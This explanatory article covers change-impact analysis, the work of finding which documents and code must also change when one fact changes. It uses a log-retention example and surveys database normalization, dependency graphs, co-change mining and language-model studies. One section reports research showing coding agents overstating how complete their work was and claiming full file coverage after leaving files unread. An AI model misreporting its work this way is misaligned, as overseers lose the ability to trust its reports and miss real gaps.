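# AI edits across linked documents and code, and the hidden inconsistencies they can leave

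## What can go wrong when one edit affects many documents

When a fact, a rule or a program's interface changes, the documents, records and code that depend on it may have to change too. This problem is much older than AI, and software engineers use change-impact analysis to work out what a change affects. AI agents, which are AI systems that read and change files or records through tools over many steps, now do a growing share of the editing. They make the same two mistakes as people, leaving dependent items out of date and altering items unrelated to the request. Both mistakes remain common in tests of recent agents, and both are easy to overlook because each file can still look sensible by itself.

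A hypothetical company keeps its server logs for 90 days and decides to cut this to 30. A manager asks an agent to change the retention period in the log policy. Six artifacts (any editable items, such as documents, database records, spreadsheets or source files) are relevant to this change. The crudest method is to replace "90" with "30" in all of them.

| Artifact | Present wording | After replacing every "90" | What the company needs |
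|---|---|---|---|
| Log policy | "We keep server logs for 90 days." | 30 days | 30 days |
| Server setting | log_retention_days = 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Customer FAQ | "We keep your logs for about three months." | No change, now false | "30 days" or "about a month" |
| Audit procedure | "After each quarter, review all of that quarter's logs." | No change, now impossible | Monthly reviews, or a monthly copy of the logs |
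| Contract template | "The provider keeps logs for 90 days." | 30 days | 30 days, if the lawyers agree |
| Invoice terms | "Payment is due within 90 days." | 30 days | 90 days, as before |

Replacing "90 days" with "30 days" everywhere to shorten log retention misses the FAQ, which says "about three months". It also misses the audit procedure, which contains no number but relies on the server keeping 90 days of logs. Auditors review each quarter's logs soon after the quarter ends, and 90 days covered all but a day or two of the quarter. In early October they will now find September's logs but none from July or August. The replacement also unintentionally cuts the time customers have to pay an invoice from 90 days to 30.

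The policy is the direct target, the item that the request names for change. The server setting, the FAQ, the audit procedure and the contract template each need a required update, a change to another item that the requested change makes necessary. The invoice terms are protected content because the request gives no reason or authority to change them. Leaving the FAQ unchanged is a missed update. Rewriting the invoice terms is over-editing, changing content that the request did not require changing. If the policy and the FAQ disagree and no error, failed test or warning reveals it, the company has a silent inconsistency.

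The request gives a good reason to change the contract template, since every new contract would otherwise commit the company to something its server no longer does, but a request about a log policy hardly gives an agent the authority to rewrite legal terms. An agent may do best to point out the clause and leave the wording to a lawyer. Customers who have already signed were promised 90 days, so the company may not be free to delete their logs early even if the template changes. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) draws the same distinction for office files, between changes that a request makes necessary, changes that it permits, and the rest of the file, which stays protected.

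Their tests of commercial office agents include cases similar to the log example. In one task, the new rule counted a flight as delayed if it was at least 15 minutes late. The agent, WorkBuddy, added the new rule to the document but left a flight that was 15 minutes late labelled "on time" in a paragraph and a table. In another task, it correctly changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the invoice had to be compliant. So the sentence that a request names can also contain protected content.

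An agent reads each passage and judges whether it is relevant, rather than replacing numbers blindly, but it can judge wrongly. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark on keeping user documentation in step with code changes, attributes many wrong judgements to surface cues. Agents made unnecessary edits because an internal name sounded like a product feature, or because an existing page mentioned the affected component. They left other pages unchanged because the wording overlapped only weakly with the code change. Similarly, an agent could miss "about three months" because the wording overlaps only weakly with the edit, or wrongly change the "90 days" in the invoice terms because it looks relevant.

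### One fact in several places

The company has written the same retention period in four places and relied on it in a fifth. There are several dependencies among the five, meaning that a change to one can make another wrong, but no one has recorded them.

Database designers call the basic problem an update anomaly. Kent (1983) explains it in *A Simple Guide to Five Normal Forms in Relational Database Theory* with an inventory table. Each row lists a part, a warehouse, the quantity in stock and the warehouse's address. The part and warehouse together identify the row, but the address depends only on the warehouse, so it is repeated for every part stored there. When the warehouse moves, someone has to correct all those rows. If they miss one, the table gives two addresses for the same warehouse.

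The remedy is normalization, which here means splitting the table in two. One table keeps the quantities, and the other lists each warehouse once, with its address. When a warehouse moves, its address needs only one edit, and there are no other copies to become inconsistent. The drawback is that a program looking for the addresses of all warehouses that stock a certain part must now search both tables and match their rows.

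The company could similarly store the retention period in one place and have the policy, the FAQ and the server fetch it from there. This would have prevented the missed update in the FAQ, but not all the others. Kent's account of the limits of normalization helps show why.

One limit of normalization is that its formal rule can miss a repeated fact when the spelling differs. The first steps of normalization use functional dependency, which means that a field Y depends on a field X if no two records may have the same X and different Ys. Kent gives the example of a father whose address appears in one son's record as "123 Main St., New York" and in another's as "123 Main Street, NYC". A designer knows that the father has one address, but under the formal definition the two spellings are two values, so there is no functional dependency and no violation to report. Similarly, somebody has to recognize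 that "90 days" and "about three months" express one fact before anyone can store it once.

Tables that are each well designed can also repeat one another's information. Kent describes one table that assigns employees to departments, another that assigns departments to locations, and a third that assigns employees to locations. All three satisfy the third normal form, the usual standard for a clean design. But if each department has one location, the third table only repeats what the first two imply, and it becomes wrong when a department moves. A policy library, a server configuration and a contract system repeat information in much the same way, and keeping them consistent is harder because different people usually maintain them.

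The audit procedure is harder still, because it relies on a conclusion drawn from the retention period without stating the period in any form. A quarterly review can cover all the logs only if the server keeps them for at least about a quarter. Raising the retention period from 90 to 120 days therefore requires no change to the procedure, but cutting it to 30 days does. The procedure depends on the retention period in both cases, but no link, import or repeated value reveals this implicit dependency. An editor also can't repair the procedure by substituting a number, because someone has to choose between reviewing the logs monthly and copying them elsewhere before the server deletes them.

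Single-source storage also has risks. If the contract template fetched the retention period automatically, the cut to 30 days would go straight into the next customer's contract without a lawyer seeing it. A careless edit can also break the link to the source. In another of Wu and Wu's tasks, the person running the test reported that WorkBuddy had replaced a spreadsheet's AVERAGE formula with a fixed number. The number was correct at the time, but checks on the file confirmed that the cell no longer responded to changes in the source data, so the next correction to that data would leave the cell out of date.

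### Loud and silent errors

Suppose a programmer deletes the function that reads the log-retention setting, in a language with a compiler (the program that translates source code into something a machine can run). If any calls to the function remain, compilation fails and the compiler prints the file and line of each one. This loud error is a nuisance, but it gives the programmer a list of places to fix.

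Nothing like this happens when the policy changes but the FAQ does not. The web page still loads, and the sentence about three months is still grammatical. *LEDGER* (2026), which proposes a system for editing long documents with agents, attributes the difference to documents lacking the formal semantics, executable structure, and compiler guarantees that code has.

Code can also contain inconsistencies that a compiler does not catch. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a case in which a user wanted to see more search results. The agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page's search code still sent an explicit limit of 100 with each query, which overrode the new default. Both pieces of code were valid, so a compiler would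 not have reported an error.

An error is reported only when something checks the particular relation that has broken. A compiler checks that a function exists and, in some languages, that its arguments have the right type, but it does not check whether a value still serves its purpose. The company could write a small test that compares the server setting with the number in the policy and reports any mismatch. Errors in the audit procedure would still go unreported unless someone had thought to check that dependency too.

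Unnoticed inconsistencies are common in text that people write and maintain. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia of November 2024 and used an AI tool to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The tool flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed 23, about 3.3% of the sample. The researchers treat this as a lower bound because the tool can miss contradictions. The causes they list include outdated information and editors' limited awareness of related content. Their preliminary studies suggested that people are generally good at judging whether two statements conflict but much worse at finding the second statement. The log example fits this pattern, since anyone shown the policy beside the FAQ would spot the problem at once.

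A reader who sees only one of the two conflicting statements cannot know that it is the wrong one. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a customer in this position. A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The page the chatbot linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, and the airline refused the partial refund. The tribunal held that a customer had no reason to know which part of the website was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 including interest and fees. The airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it is unclear whether the answer came from an old policy, which would make it a missed update, or from somewhere else.

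Documents can agree with each other and still be wrong because, as Wu and Wu point out, every location can repeat the same wrong value. If the manager had typed 13 instead of 30, a thorough agent would have produced consistent documents and a server that deletes logs after 13 days.

### When an agent makes the edits

An employee who updates the policy by hand may open two or three files. An agent can search a whole document store and rewrite dozens of files in response to one sentence, which helps prevent missed updates but creates more opportunities for over-editing. Some evidence that agents make larger changes comes from infrastructure code, the configuration files that set up servers, networks and access rights and often contain log-retention settings. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests, which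 are proposed sets of changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject, and found that those from agents were about four times as large as those from people. The factor of four may not carry over to other kinds of work, because studies of other code disagree even on whether agents' changes are larger or smaller, as *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) notes.

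Large changes are riskier when people don't read them closely. Agarwal and colleagues found that maintainers of public projects merge agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discuss them less. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for pull requests written by people. However, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14% by early 2026. Reviewers can also overlook a missing update because a review covers only what the change contains. A reviewer looking at the new policy and the new server setting would see two correct edits, but not the update that was missed.

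For the rest, the manager depends on the agent's own report, which is a weak safeguard. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document work, finds that agents make locally plausible edits while losing track of the overall state of the document, and an agent that has lost track cannot reliably report what is missing. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports by coding agents against records of what the agents had done and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of 339 reported claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, the most common problem was overstating how complete the work was, which accounted for 110 claims. One agent converted a form to use a dropdown list and reported that "All changes are in place", although other controls on the same page still had the old text boxes.

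An agent may not have opened the file that matters. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, each set small enough for the model to read in full. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unread, even though a single distinctive line was enough to count a file as read. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed full coverage in its final report or did not mention the gap. These agents were reviewing files, not editing them, but an agent that changes the log policy also has to find the audit procedure by reading it.

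## Tracing the effects of a change through dependencies and past changes

Programmers were looking for things like the company's overlooked audit procedure long before AI agents existed. Arnold and Bohner (1993), in *Impact Analysis*, define this work as finding out what to modify to make a change, or what the change might lead to. A later textbook chapter by Jönsson and Lindvall, also titled *Impact Analysis*, quotes a fuller definition from Bohner and Arnold's 1996 book, which involves estimating both side effects and ripple effects before making the change. Side effects are unintended behaviours that a modification introduces, and programmers try to avoid them. Ripple effects are effects on other parts of the system, such as the FAQ becoming out of date. They are unavoidable because of how the system fits together, so someone has to find and deal with them.

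Tracing the effects of a change is hard partly because there is no universal definition of a dependency between software artifacts, only algorithms that approximate one (Tóth, 2010, *A comparison of programmers' opinions in change impact analysis*). *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis* (Yan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) groups the automatic methods by the evidence they use: the structure of the code, similarities in its wording, records of the program running, and the history of past changes.

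### Comparing the estimate with the outcome

Arnold and Bohner describe a change with three sets of items. The starting impact set contains the items that someone initially expects the change to affect, which in the log example is just the policy. An analysis method expands this into the estimated impact set, which always includes the starting set. The actual impact set contains the items that people modify, which can depend on how they carry out the change. For example, the company may have to edit a backup script if it copies its logs elsewhere before the server deletes them, but it could leave the script alone if it moved to monthly reviews.

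The find-and-replace from the log example can serve as a crude analysis method. It flags the four artifacts that contain "90": the policy, the server setting, the contract template and the invoice terms. The change affects five artifacts: the policy, the setting, the FAQ, the audit procedure and the contract template. Three artifacts are on both lists, so precision (the share of flagged artifacts that are affected) is 3/4, and recall (the share of affected artifacts that are flagged) is 3/5. The contract template counts as affected regardless of who has the authority to reword it.

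A method can easily raise one of these figures while lowering the other. Flagging every document in a store of 10,000 gives perfect recall, but the precision for this change would be 5/10,000, and someone would have to read the whole store. Flagging only the policy gives perfect precision but a recall of 1/5.

Bohner and Arnold proposed simpler measures that compare the sizes of the sets. One divides the size of the estimated set by the size of the actual set, and the ideal result is 1. Find-and-replace scores 4/5. If an unrelated warranty also lasted 90 days, find-and-replace would flag that too and score 5/5, although two of the five flagged items would be wrong and two affected items would still be missing. Jönsson and Lindvall therefore treat sets that only partly overlap as a failure of the method, whatever the ratio.

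Measuring recall also requires knowing what the change affected. If nobody at the company notices the problem with the audit procedure, the record of edits lists only four artifacts, and find-and-replace appears to have a recall of 3/4 instead of 3/5. Arnold and Bohner avoid this difficulty by assuming in their examples that people carried out the change correctly, but researchers who take their answers from real edit histories can't assume that.

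### Following dependencies through code

Compilers already do a simple impact analysis after an edit. As Arnold and Bohner describe it, the compiler detects the edited parts of the program, then uses a graph of dependencies built during earlier compilations to work out what else it has to recompile. Tools for programmers apply the same idea to individual functions, classes and settings. On the hypothetical company's code, such a tool would work as follows.

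1. It reads the source code and creates a node for every function, class and setting.
2. It draws an arrow from each node to every node that it uses. The function get_retention reads the setting log_retention_days, delete_old_logs calls get_retention, and nightly_job calls delete_old_logs.
3. The programmer names the item that will change, here the setting. The tool follows the arrows backwards from it and finds get_retention, which uses it directly.
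4. The tool repeats the search from each node it has just found until no new ones turn up. This adds delete_old_logs, nightly_job and anything that uses nightly_job.

The final list contains every item from which a chain of arrows leads to the setting, whether or not the item needs an update. The nightly job, for example, only starts the deletion, so it works the same whether the server keeps logs for 30 days or 90. But if the job also sends invoices, the tool still flags the billing report that waits for it and everything that uses that report.

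Jönsson and Lindvall illustrate the problem with six items and a few arrows between them. When they follow every chain to its end, each item affects all the others, so the result doesn't help the programmer decide where to look. They consider two remedies. The tool could ignore items beyond a certain number of steps, but the number of steps is a poor guide because some kinds of dependency pass a change on much further than others. Or it could label each arrow with its type and follow only the types that would pass on this change. For example, renaming get_retention usually affects only the functions that call it by name, whereas making it return hours instead of days could also affect a function several calls away that uses the result.

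The size of the items a tool tracks also matters. In Arnold and Bohner's example, the tool tracks whole paragraphs of a text document. The programmer marks one paragraph as changed and the tool flags four more, which at six sentences each means 24 more sentences to read. Only a few of these need attention, and a tool that tracked sentences might have flagged only those.

Other dependencies never enter the graph. A program that uses reflection looks up a function at run time by a name stored as text. If it joins "delete_" and "old_logs" to form the name, a tool scanning the source code finds no call to delete_old_logs. Late binding, which Jönsson and Lindvall mention as a source of hidden dependencies, has a similar effect because the program chooses between versions of an operation only when it runs. Ramadhanty, Pârtachi and colleagues (2026), in *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset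 of Incomplete Software Changes*, give build files as another example. These files contain the instructions for assembling a program and may need updating when the source code changes, even though nothing in the code calls them. The audit procedure is also missing from the graph because no code calls it, and finding dependencies between passages of prose takes different techniques.

Better tools can narrow these gaps but not close them. Yan and colleagues note that computing a program's full set of dependencies is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every program. One reason is that a dependency may matter only when a certain condition holds, and no algorithm can always determine whether that condition will ever hold. A tool must therefore include some dependencies that never matter or leave out some that do. Yan and colleagues also say that methods that rely on program structure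 tend to produce large impact sets with low precision.

A tool can also run the program and record which functions call one another. This catches calls made through reflection and gives more accurate impact sets, but it takes much more computation and covers only what happened during the recording. If the company recorded its server for a week in February, it would miss a clean-up job that runs at the end of each quarter.

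### Slices, recorded links and inspection

Program slicing, which Weiser introduced in 1979, looks inside functions at individual statements. A slice contains only the code on which a chosen variable depends. Take a four-line program:

1. Read the number of retention days from the settings.
2. Subtract it from today's date to get a cutoff date.
3. Delete all logs from before the cutoff date.
4. Add up the unpaid invoices.

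The slice for the cutoff date contains lines 1 and 2, because line 2 uses a number from line 1. Tracing the dependencies in the other direction shows that a change to line 1 could affect lines 2 and 3. Line 4 is in neither result. Jönsson and Lindvall describe a version of slicing that divides the whole program into a slice around the changed variable and a remainder, and guarantees that changes within the slice do not affect the remainder. The guarantee helps programmers avoid unwanted effects as well as find necessary updates, but it holds only for dependencies that the analysis can detect. Slices of large programs are often large, and Yan and colleagues include slicing among the methods that flag too much.

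People can also record dependencies that no tool would detect. Engineers call these records traceability links and use them to connect requirements, designs, code, tests and documents. *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (2017), an interview study, traces the idea to a 1968 NATO conference on software engineering. It stresses that analyzing source code alone is not enough in safety-critical work, because engineers must also know which requirements a change affects and which tests to rerun.

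A common format is the traceability matrix, a table with one row and one column for each item and a mark wherever the row's item affects the column's. If the company had kept one, a mark between the log policy and the audit procedure would have exposed the problem with the quarterly reviews. But a mark alone doesn't show how one item affects another. Jönsson and Lindvall cite a finding by Ramesh and Jarke that people interpret the same link differently, so a user may think it means that one item implements another while a developer thinks it means that one constrains the other. A more informative link could state that the audit procedure needs at least a quarter's worth of logs, so that only a cut below that would need attention.

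Traceability links work only if somebody notices each dependency, records it and keeps the record up to date. Jönsson and Lindvall report that models in industry are often out of date and traceability information is only partial. The tools of their time offered limited help. Of the 29 requirements-management tools with traceability support that they surveyed, only nine had websites that explicitly mentioned links from requirements to other kinds of items, such as code and tests.

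Václav Rajlich, a software engineering researcher, developed an interactive approach in which a tool suggests places to look and a person decides whether each one needs a change. He and his colleagues built it into JRipples, an add-on for a Java programming environment. The programmer first marks the class that will change, and JRipples marks its neighbours in the dependency graph "Next Visit". The programmer then opens each neighbour and marks it if it needs a change, which adds its own neighbours to the list. If it doesn't need one, the search goes no further in that direction. The analysis ends when no unvisited items remain.

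This avoids the many false alarms that come from following every chain automatically. In the log example, the programmer would look at the nightly job, see that the number of days makes no difference to it, and never have to open the billing report. But one wrong judgement about an item can leave everything beyond it unchecked. An item that needs no edit can also still pass on a change, as when a function passes along a value without using it, so the programmer has to consider what lies beyond the item too. When the list is long, the order of inspection matters. JRipples' *Impact Set Connections analysis module* helps by counting, for each candidate, how many of the items already marked as impacted or changed are connected to it, on the theory that closer connections make a change more likely. Its manual warns that the measure is very approximate.

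### Expected numbers of changes

Haney's 1972 paper on module connection analysis, often called the first paper on impact analysis, replaces the yes-or-no arrows with probabilities. Each pair of modules (separate parts of a program) has a probability that changing one will require changing the other. A team can estimate these probabilities from its records of earlier changes.

Suppose a change to module A requires a change to module B with probability 0.5, and a change to B requires a change to A with probability 0.2. On average, one change to A then leads to 0.5 changes to B, which lead to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 further changes to A, and so on.

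| Round | Expected changes to A | Expected changes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial change | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0 |
| All rounds, without end | 1.11 | 0.56 |

The total is about 1.67 changes, including the first. To get the same answer for any number of modules, Haney arranges the probabilities in a matrix P, in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a change to module i requires one to module j. The initial changes form a row vector a. The first round of consequences is aP, the second is aP², and the sum of all rounds is

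a + aP + aP² + aP³ + … = a(I − P)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, a is (1, 0) and P has the rows (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0). The determinant of I − P is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, so the expected changes are 1/0.9 = 1.11 for A and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for B.

In this model, the work can grow quickly when modules depend heavily on each other. If both probabilities were 0.9, one change to A would lead to 1.9/0.19 = 10 changes in all. If both were 1, every repair would require another and the sum would be infinite. A programmer who checks only the direct neighbours of the first change would miss most of the ten changes, because they come from later rounds.

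The result is a count of changes, including repeated changes to the same module, so it is more useful for planning work than for finding a particular item that needs an update. The method also uses one fixed probability for each pair of modules, which would not suit the log policy and the audit procedure, because the direction of the change matters there.

### How well developers predict changes

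Mikael Lindvall and Kristian Sandahl studied how accurately developers at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson predicted the effects of new requirements. The developers made the predictions during their normal work, and the project used them to estimate costs and choose which requirements to implement. The system had 136 C++ classes, which are units of code that combine data with the functions that use it. Jönsson and Lindvall report combined results for all the requirements.

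| | Changed | Did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to change | 30 | 0 |
| Not predicted to change | 64 | 42 |

Every class the developers named did change, so their precision was 100%. But they named only 30 of the 94 classes that changed, a recall of about 32%. Overall, they classified 72 of the 136 classes correctly, or 53%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.22.

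Precision is perfect partly because the table combines the requirements. When the researchers looked at each requirement separately, they found it fairly common for a class that developers had predicted would change for one requirement to change only because of another. Such a prediction was wrong for its own requirement but counts as right in the table. Developers also predicted too few classes for most of the individual requirements, so combining them does not alone explain the low recall. In the worst case, seven times as many classes changed as developers had predicted.

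Flagging all 136 classes would have given a recall of 100% and a precision of 69%, since 94 of them did change. The precision is that high because the release was so extensive, and the same approach would do far worse for a single small requirement. Still, the developers could probably have named many more classes before false alarms became a serious problem. Jönsson and Lindvall recommend making two predictions, one optimistic and one deliberately pessimistic, and using past projects to learn where between them the actual result usually falls. They add that developers often find the pessimistic prediction hard to believe because it includes so much of the system.

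The developers mostly asked knowledgeable colleagues and read the source code. About half also consulted the project's design models, but the developers considered these too coarse and did not trust them to be up to date. According to Lindvall's summary of the wider four-year study, developers also did not know how well they predicted change. That makes the errors harder to correct, because someone who believes the list is complete has little reason to keep looking. The evidence comes from one company in the 1990s, and modern programming tools make it much easier to find every use of a function, but they help less with dependencies that a search of the code cannot reveal.

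### Files that change together

Past edits can reveal some dependencies between files. Programmers usually keep their files in a version-control system, which stores each set of saved changes as a commit. If two files have often changed in the same commit, a future change to one may well require a change to the other, even if nothing in the code links them. A co-change rule, written A → B, means that when A changes, B is likely to change too.

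The evidence for a rule "A → B" is described by its support, the share of all commits that changed both files, and its confidence, the share of commits changing A that also changed B. Suppose the company's history has 200 commits, of which 10 changed the settings file, 40 changed the clean-up script, and 8 changed both. The rule "settings → script" has a support of 8/200, or 4%, and a confidence of 8/10, or 80%, so a programmer who edits only the settings should probably check the script. The reverse rule has the same support but a confidence of 8/40, or 20%, because most edits to the script have nothing to do with the settings.

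A rule can have high confidence based on very little evidence. If a file has changed only once, in a commit with 12 others, it has a confidence of 100% for all 12. The support of 1/200 shows that the evidence is weak. Ramadhanty and colleagues note that early tools set strict minimum values to exclude such rules, so they could make suggestions in only a few situations. More recent tools accept weaker rules and rank the best candidates first.

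Researchers used to test these tools by taking a commit, hiding one or more of its files and checking whether the tool could name them. That measures how well a tool finds files that programmers remembered to change, but in practice they need help finding the ones they forget. Ramadhanty and colleagues therefore collected real omissions from 17 open-source Apache Software Foundation projects. They used bug reports in which developers had recorded that earlier work caused the bug, and matched the commits that fixed each bug with the commits that introduced it. They counted a file as overlooked if the fix changed it but the original change did not, even though the file already existed at the time.

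Of 2,428 such pairs, 1,109 had at least one overlooked file, so 45.7% of the bug-causing changes were incomplete by this definition. Developers had overlooked a single file in 49.5% of the incomplete changes, and five or fewer in 89.4%.

The 45.7% covers only changes that developers later linked to a bug, so it is not a rate for all software changes. The sample leaves out changes that caused no trouble and omissions that nobody noticed. Even among resolved bug reports, only 2.58% had the kind of link the researchers needed. They argue that experienced developers are more likely to record such links, so the true rate may be higher, but this does not correct for sampling only changes that went wrong. The definition of an overlooked file is also imprecise. It includes any file with unrelated code that programmers tidied up while fixing a bug, and it excludes missing updates inside files that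 the original commit changed.

Co-change rules could identify 69.7% of the overlooked files overall. The paper also gives an average of 63.9%, but its per-project results don't produce that number (their plain average is 71.2%), so 69.7% is the better figure to use. The paper counts a file as identifiable if it appears anywhere in the list of suggestions, however long. The results are much weaker for lists short enough that a programmer might read them.

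| With rules from the full project history | Bug traced to one commit | Bug traced to several commits |
|---|---|---|
| At least one overlooked file in the first 20 suggestions | 38.6% | 29.1% |
| Average share of overlooked files in the first 20 | 26.8% | 18.3% |
| Average share of overlooked files anywhere in the list | 76.4% | 77.1% |

When only one file is missing, as in about half of the incomplete changes, a list of 20 suggestions can contain at most one correct file, so its precision is at most 5%. The programmer then checks at least 19 files unnecessarily, and in most cases all 20. Ranking suggestions first by confidence worked better than ranking them by support or any other measure the researchers tried, so these results already reflect a good ordering. Combining several commits into one larger change makes the results worse, because each additional file adds suggestions that push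 the correct ones further down the list.

The commit history can be unreliable. Yan and colleagues point out that new projects have too little of it, that old patterns can become misleading, and that many commits are tangled, meaning they mix changes made for different purposes. A commit that corrects the log settings and fixes a spelling mistake on the careers page creates a false connection between the two. Ramadhanty and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring commits with more than 30 files. They also found that including old commits helped on balance. For bugs traced to one commit, using only a quarter of the history lowered the average share of overlooked files that appeared anywhere in the list of suggestions from 76.4% to 63.1%. The share of cases with a correct file in the first 20 suggestions fell only from 38.6% to 36.1%.

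Because the methods fail in different ways, researchers have tried combining them. Yan and colleagues cite work by Kagdi and colleagues in which combining change history with similarities in wording worked better than using either alone, and their own system adds a language model to a dependency graph. For the company's FAQ, similar wording might reveal a connection that is missing from the change history. If the staff forgot to update the page each time they changed the log policy, the two files never appear in the same commit, so no co-change rule would suggest updating the page the next time.

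## Using language models to predict what a change affects

The methods in the previous section would find the company's audit procedure only if someone had recorded its link to the log policy or the two had often changed together. A language model can instead read that auditors review a whole quarter's logs and infer that a 30-day limit makes this impossible.

Researchers test this ability by giving a model a first change, called the seed, and having it list the other items that must change as a result. If the seed is the cut in the log policy, a perfect answer lists the four other artifacts it affects. Some tests also supply a bug report or a written reason for the change, and some supply a diff, which shows the changed lines before and after. The diff can matter a lot, because only a cut in the retention period affects the audit procedure, and a model given only the fact that the policy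 changed can't distinguish a cut from an increase. The task requires one complete prediction, whereas systems such as CodePlan recompute the effects after each edit.

Most of these studies combine precision and recall into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Find-and-replace in the log example has an F1 of 67%, while flagging all 10,000 documents in the store scores 0.1%.

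### Asking a model directly

Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025), in *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on 40 commits from 14 open-source Java projects. In one commit, a programmer changed a counter from a plain integer to a counter object, so the code that sets up the surrounding class had to create that object. The change to the counter was the seed, or starting change, and the change to the set-up code was what the models had to predict. Two of the researchers read every commit, agreed on the seeds and identified 192 pairs of linked changes.

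Each model received the names of the seeds and a link to the pre-commit version of the project on GitHub, which it could browse with a web search tool. An answer counted only if it matched an affected item's full name exactly.

For both models, the median precision, recall and F1 were all 0, so each model identified none of the affected items on at least half of the commits. GPT-5's upper quartile, the score that the best quarter of commits met or exceeded, was 27% for precision, 18% for recall and 22% for F1. GPT-5-mini's upper quartiles were all 0. Adding the diff left the median F1 at 0 but raised the upper-quartile F1 to 40% for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-5-mini.

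Part of the problem was that the models saw little of the code. When GPT-5-mini had the diff, it opened none of the project's folders for 22 of the 40 commits, so it could do little more than guess. But GPT-5 opened at least one folder for every commit in the first experiment and still had a median of 0. The researchers ran each test only once, on a small sample, so the exact quartiles could easily change if the tests were repeated.

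### Letting program analysis propose candidates

Predicting what a change affects is easier for a model if another program first narrows down the places to look. *From Seed to Scope* (Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) presents a system called RIPPLE that works this way. RIPPLE uses dependencies and past changes to assemble a set of candidates. A language model then reads the seed and the bug report and writes the purpose of the change and a plan for making it. It then uses the purpose and plan to decide which candidates the change affects.

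On 100 commits from Apache projects, RIPPLE with GPT-4o had an average precision of 28.2%, a recall of 36.3% and an F1 of 25.0%. Yadavally and Nguyen report that its F1 was 39.7% to 380.8% higher than those of existing methods. These gains are relative, so if RIPPLE's F1 of 25.0% was 39.7% higher than an existing method's, that method's F1 was about 18%.

RIPPLE's model can only choose among the candidates, so it cannot recover an item that the first phase missed. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) presents katIA, a system without this restriction. Its first phase lists only each seed's direct neighbours in the code, which for a function are the functions that call it and the functions it calls. In the second phase, a language model receives this list with the seeds and the bug report. It removes items that probably need no change and can add others,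 including functions that do not exist yet.

The single-prompt version of katIA does all of this in one request to the model. The other version divides the work among three "agents", although each is only a request to a model and has no tools. The first gathers evidence about each candidate and possible additions, the second uses the evidence to revise the list, and the third puts it into the required format. The researchers tested both versions on 263 commits from 22 Apache projects.

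| Version of katIA | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only, no language model | 15.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| Single prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini | 18.7% | 19.8% | 15.8% |
| Single prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, Qwen3 Coder Plus | 32.2% | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| Three agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.9% | 33.8% | 29.1% |

(The F1 scores are lower than the other two columns suggest because the researchers calculated F1 for each commit and then took the average.)

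Direct neighbours make up only about a quarter of the affected code, so a model that only filters a list of them will miss most of it. With a single prompt, Gemini doubled the precision but found no more of the affected items. Using three agents raised its recall from 23.1% to 33.8% with no loss of precision, though it still missed about two-thirds of the affected items. The median time rose from 0.6 to 11.2 seconds, and the cost rose 13-fold but stayed below one US cent per commit. The study did not test whether the improvement came from dividing the task, writing down the evidence or making more requests.

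Some models also returned different lists when given the same prompt again. When the researchers ran the single prompt three times, Gemini returned the same list every time for 262 of the 263 commits, Qwen for 110, and GPT-5.4 Mini for 57. A programmer who runs an inconsistent tool once may miss an item that a second run would have found.

### Deciding which change came first

A commit shows what changed but not which change made the others necessary, so researchers need a rule for choosing the seed. The RIPPLE study used the function with the most direct and indirect dependencies. Yan and colleagues, in the dependency graph work described earlier, used each changed function in turn. Stengg and colleagues argue that both rules can bias the results.

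Suppose a programmer fixes get_retention and then has to adjust delete_old_logs, which many other functions use. RIPPLE's rule would select delete_old_logs as the seed, and the tool would then have to predict the change to get_retention, which reverses cause and effect. The rule also always picks one seed, although a commit can have several.

For katIA, three researchers instead read the commits and bug reports and labelled 1,931 changed items as seeds, affected items or unrelated edits. This was difficult even though they could see the finished change. On 100 commits that all three labelled, an average of 51% of the items that at least one of any two researchers listed as affected were on both lists. Scoring one researcher's list against another's would therefore give an F1 of roughly 68%. Disagreement about the labels may explain some of katIA's low scores, but 29% is still far below 68%.

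Under a looser rule for matching names, the three-agent version of katIA has an F1 of 33.3%, compared with the 25.0% reported for RIPPLE. Stengg and colleagues call this comparison approximate. The two systems used different commits, seeds and language models, so the figures don't show which design is better. All the models in these code studies are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, which could well score higher.

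### Adding dependencies to the code that agents read

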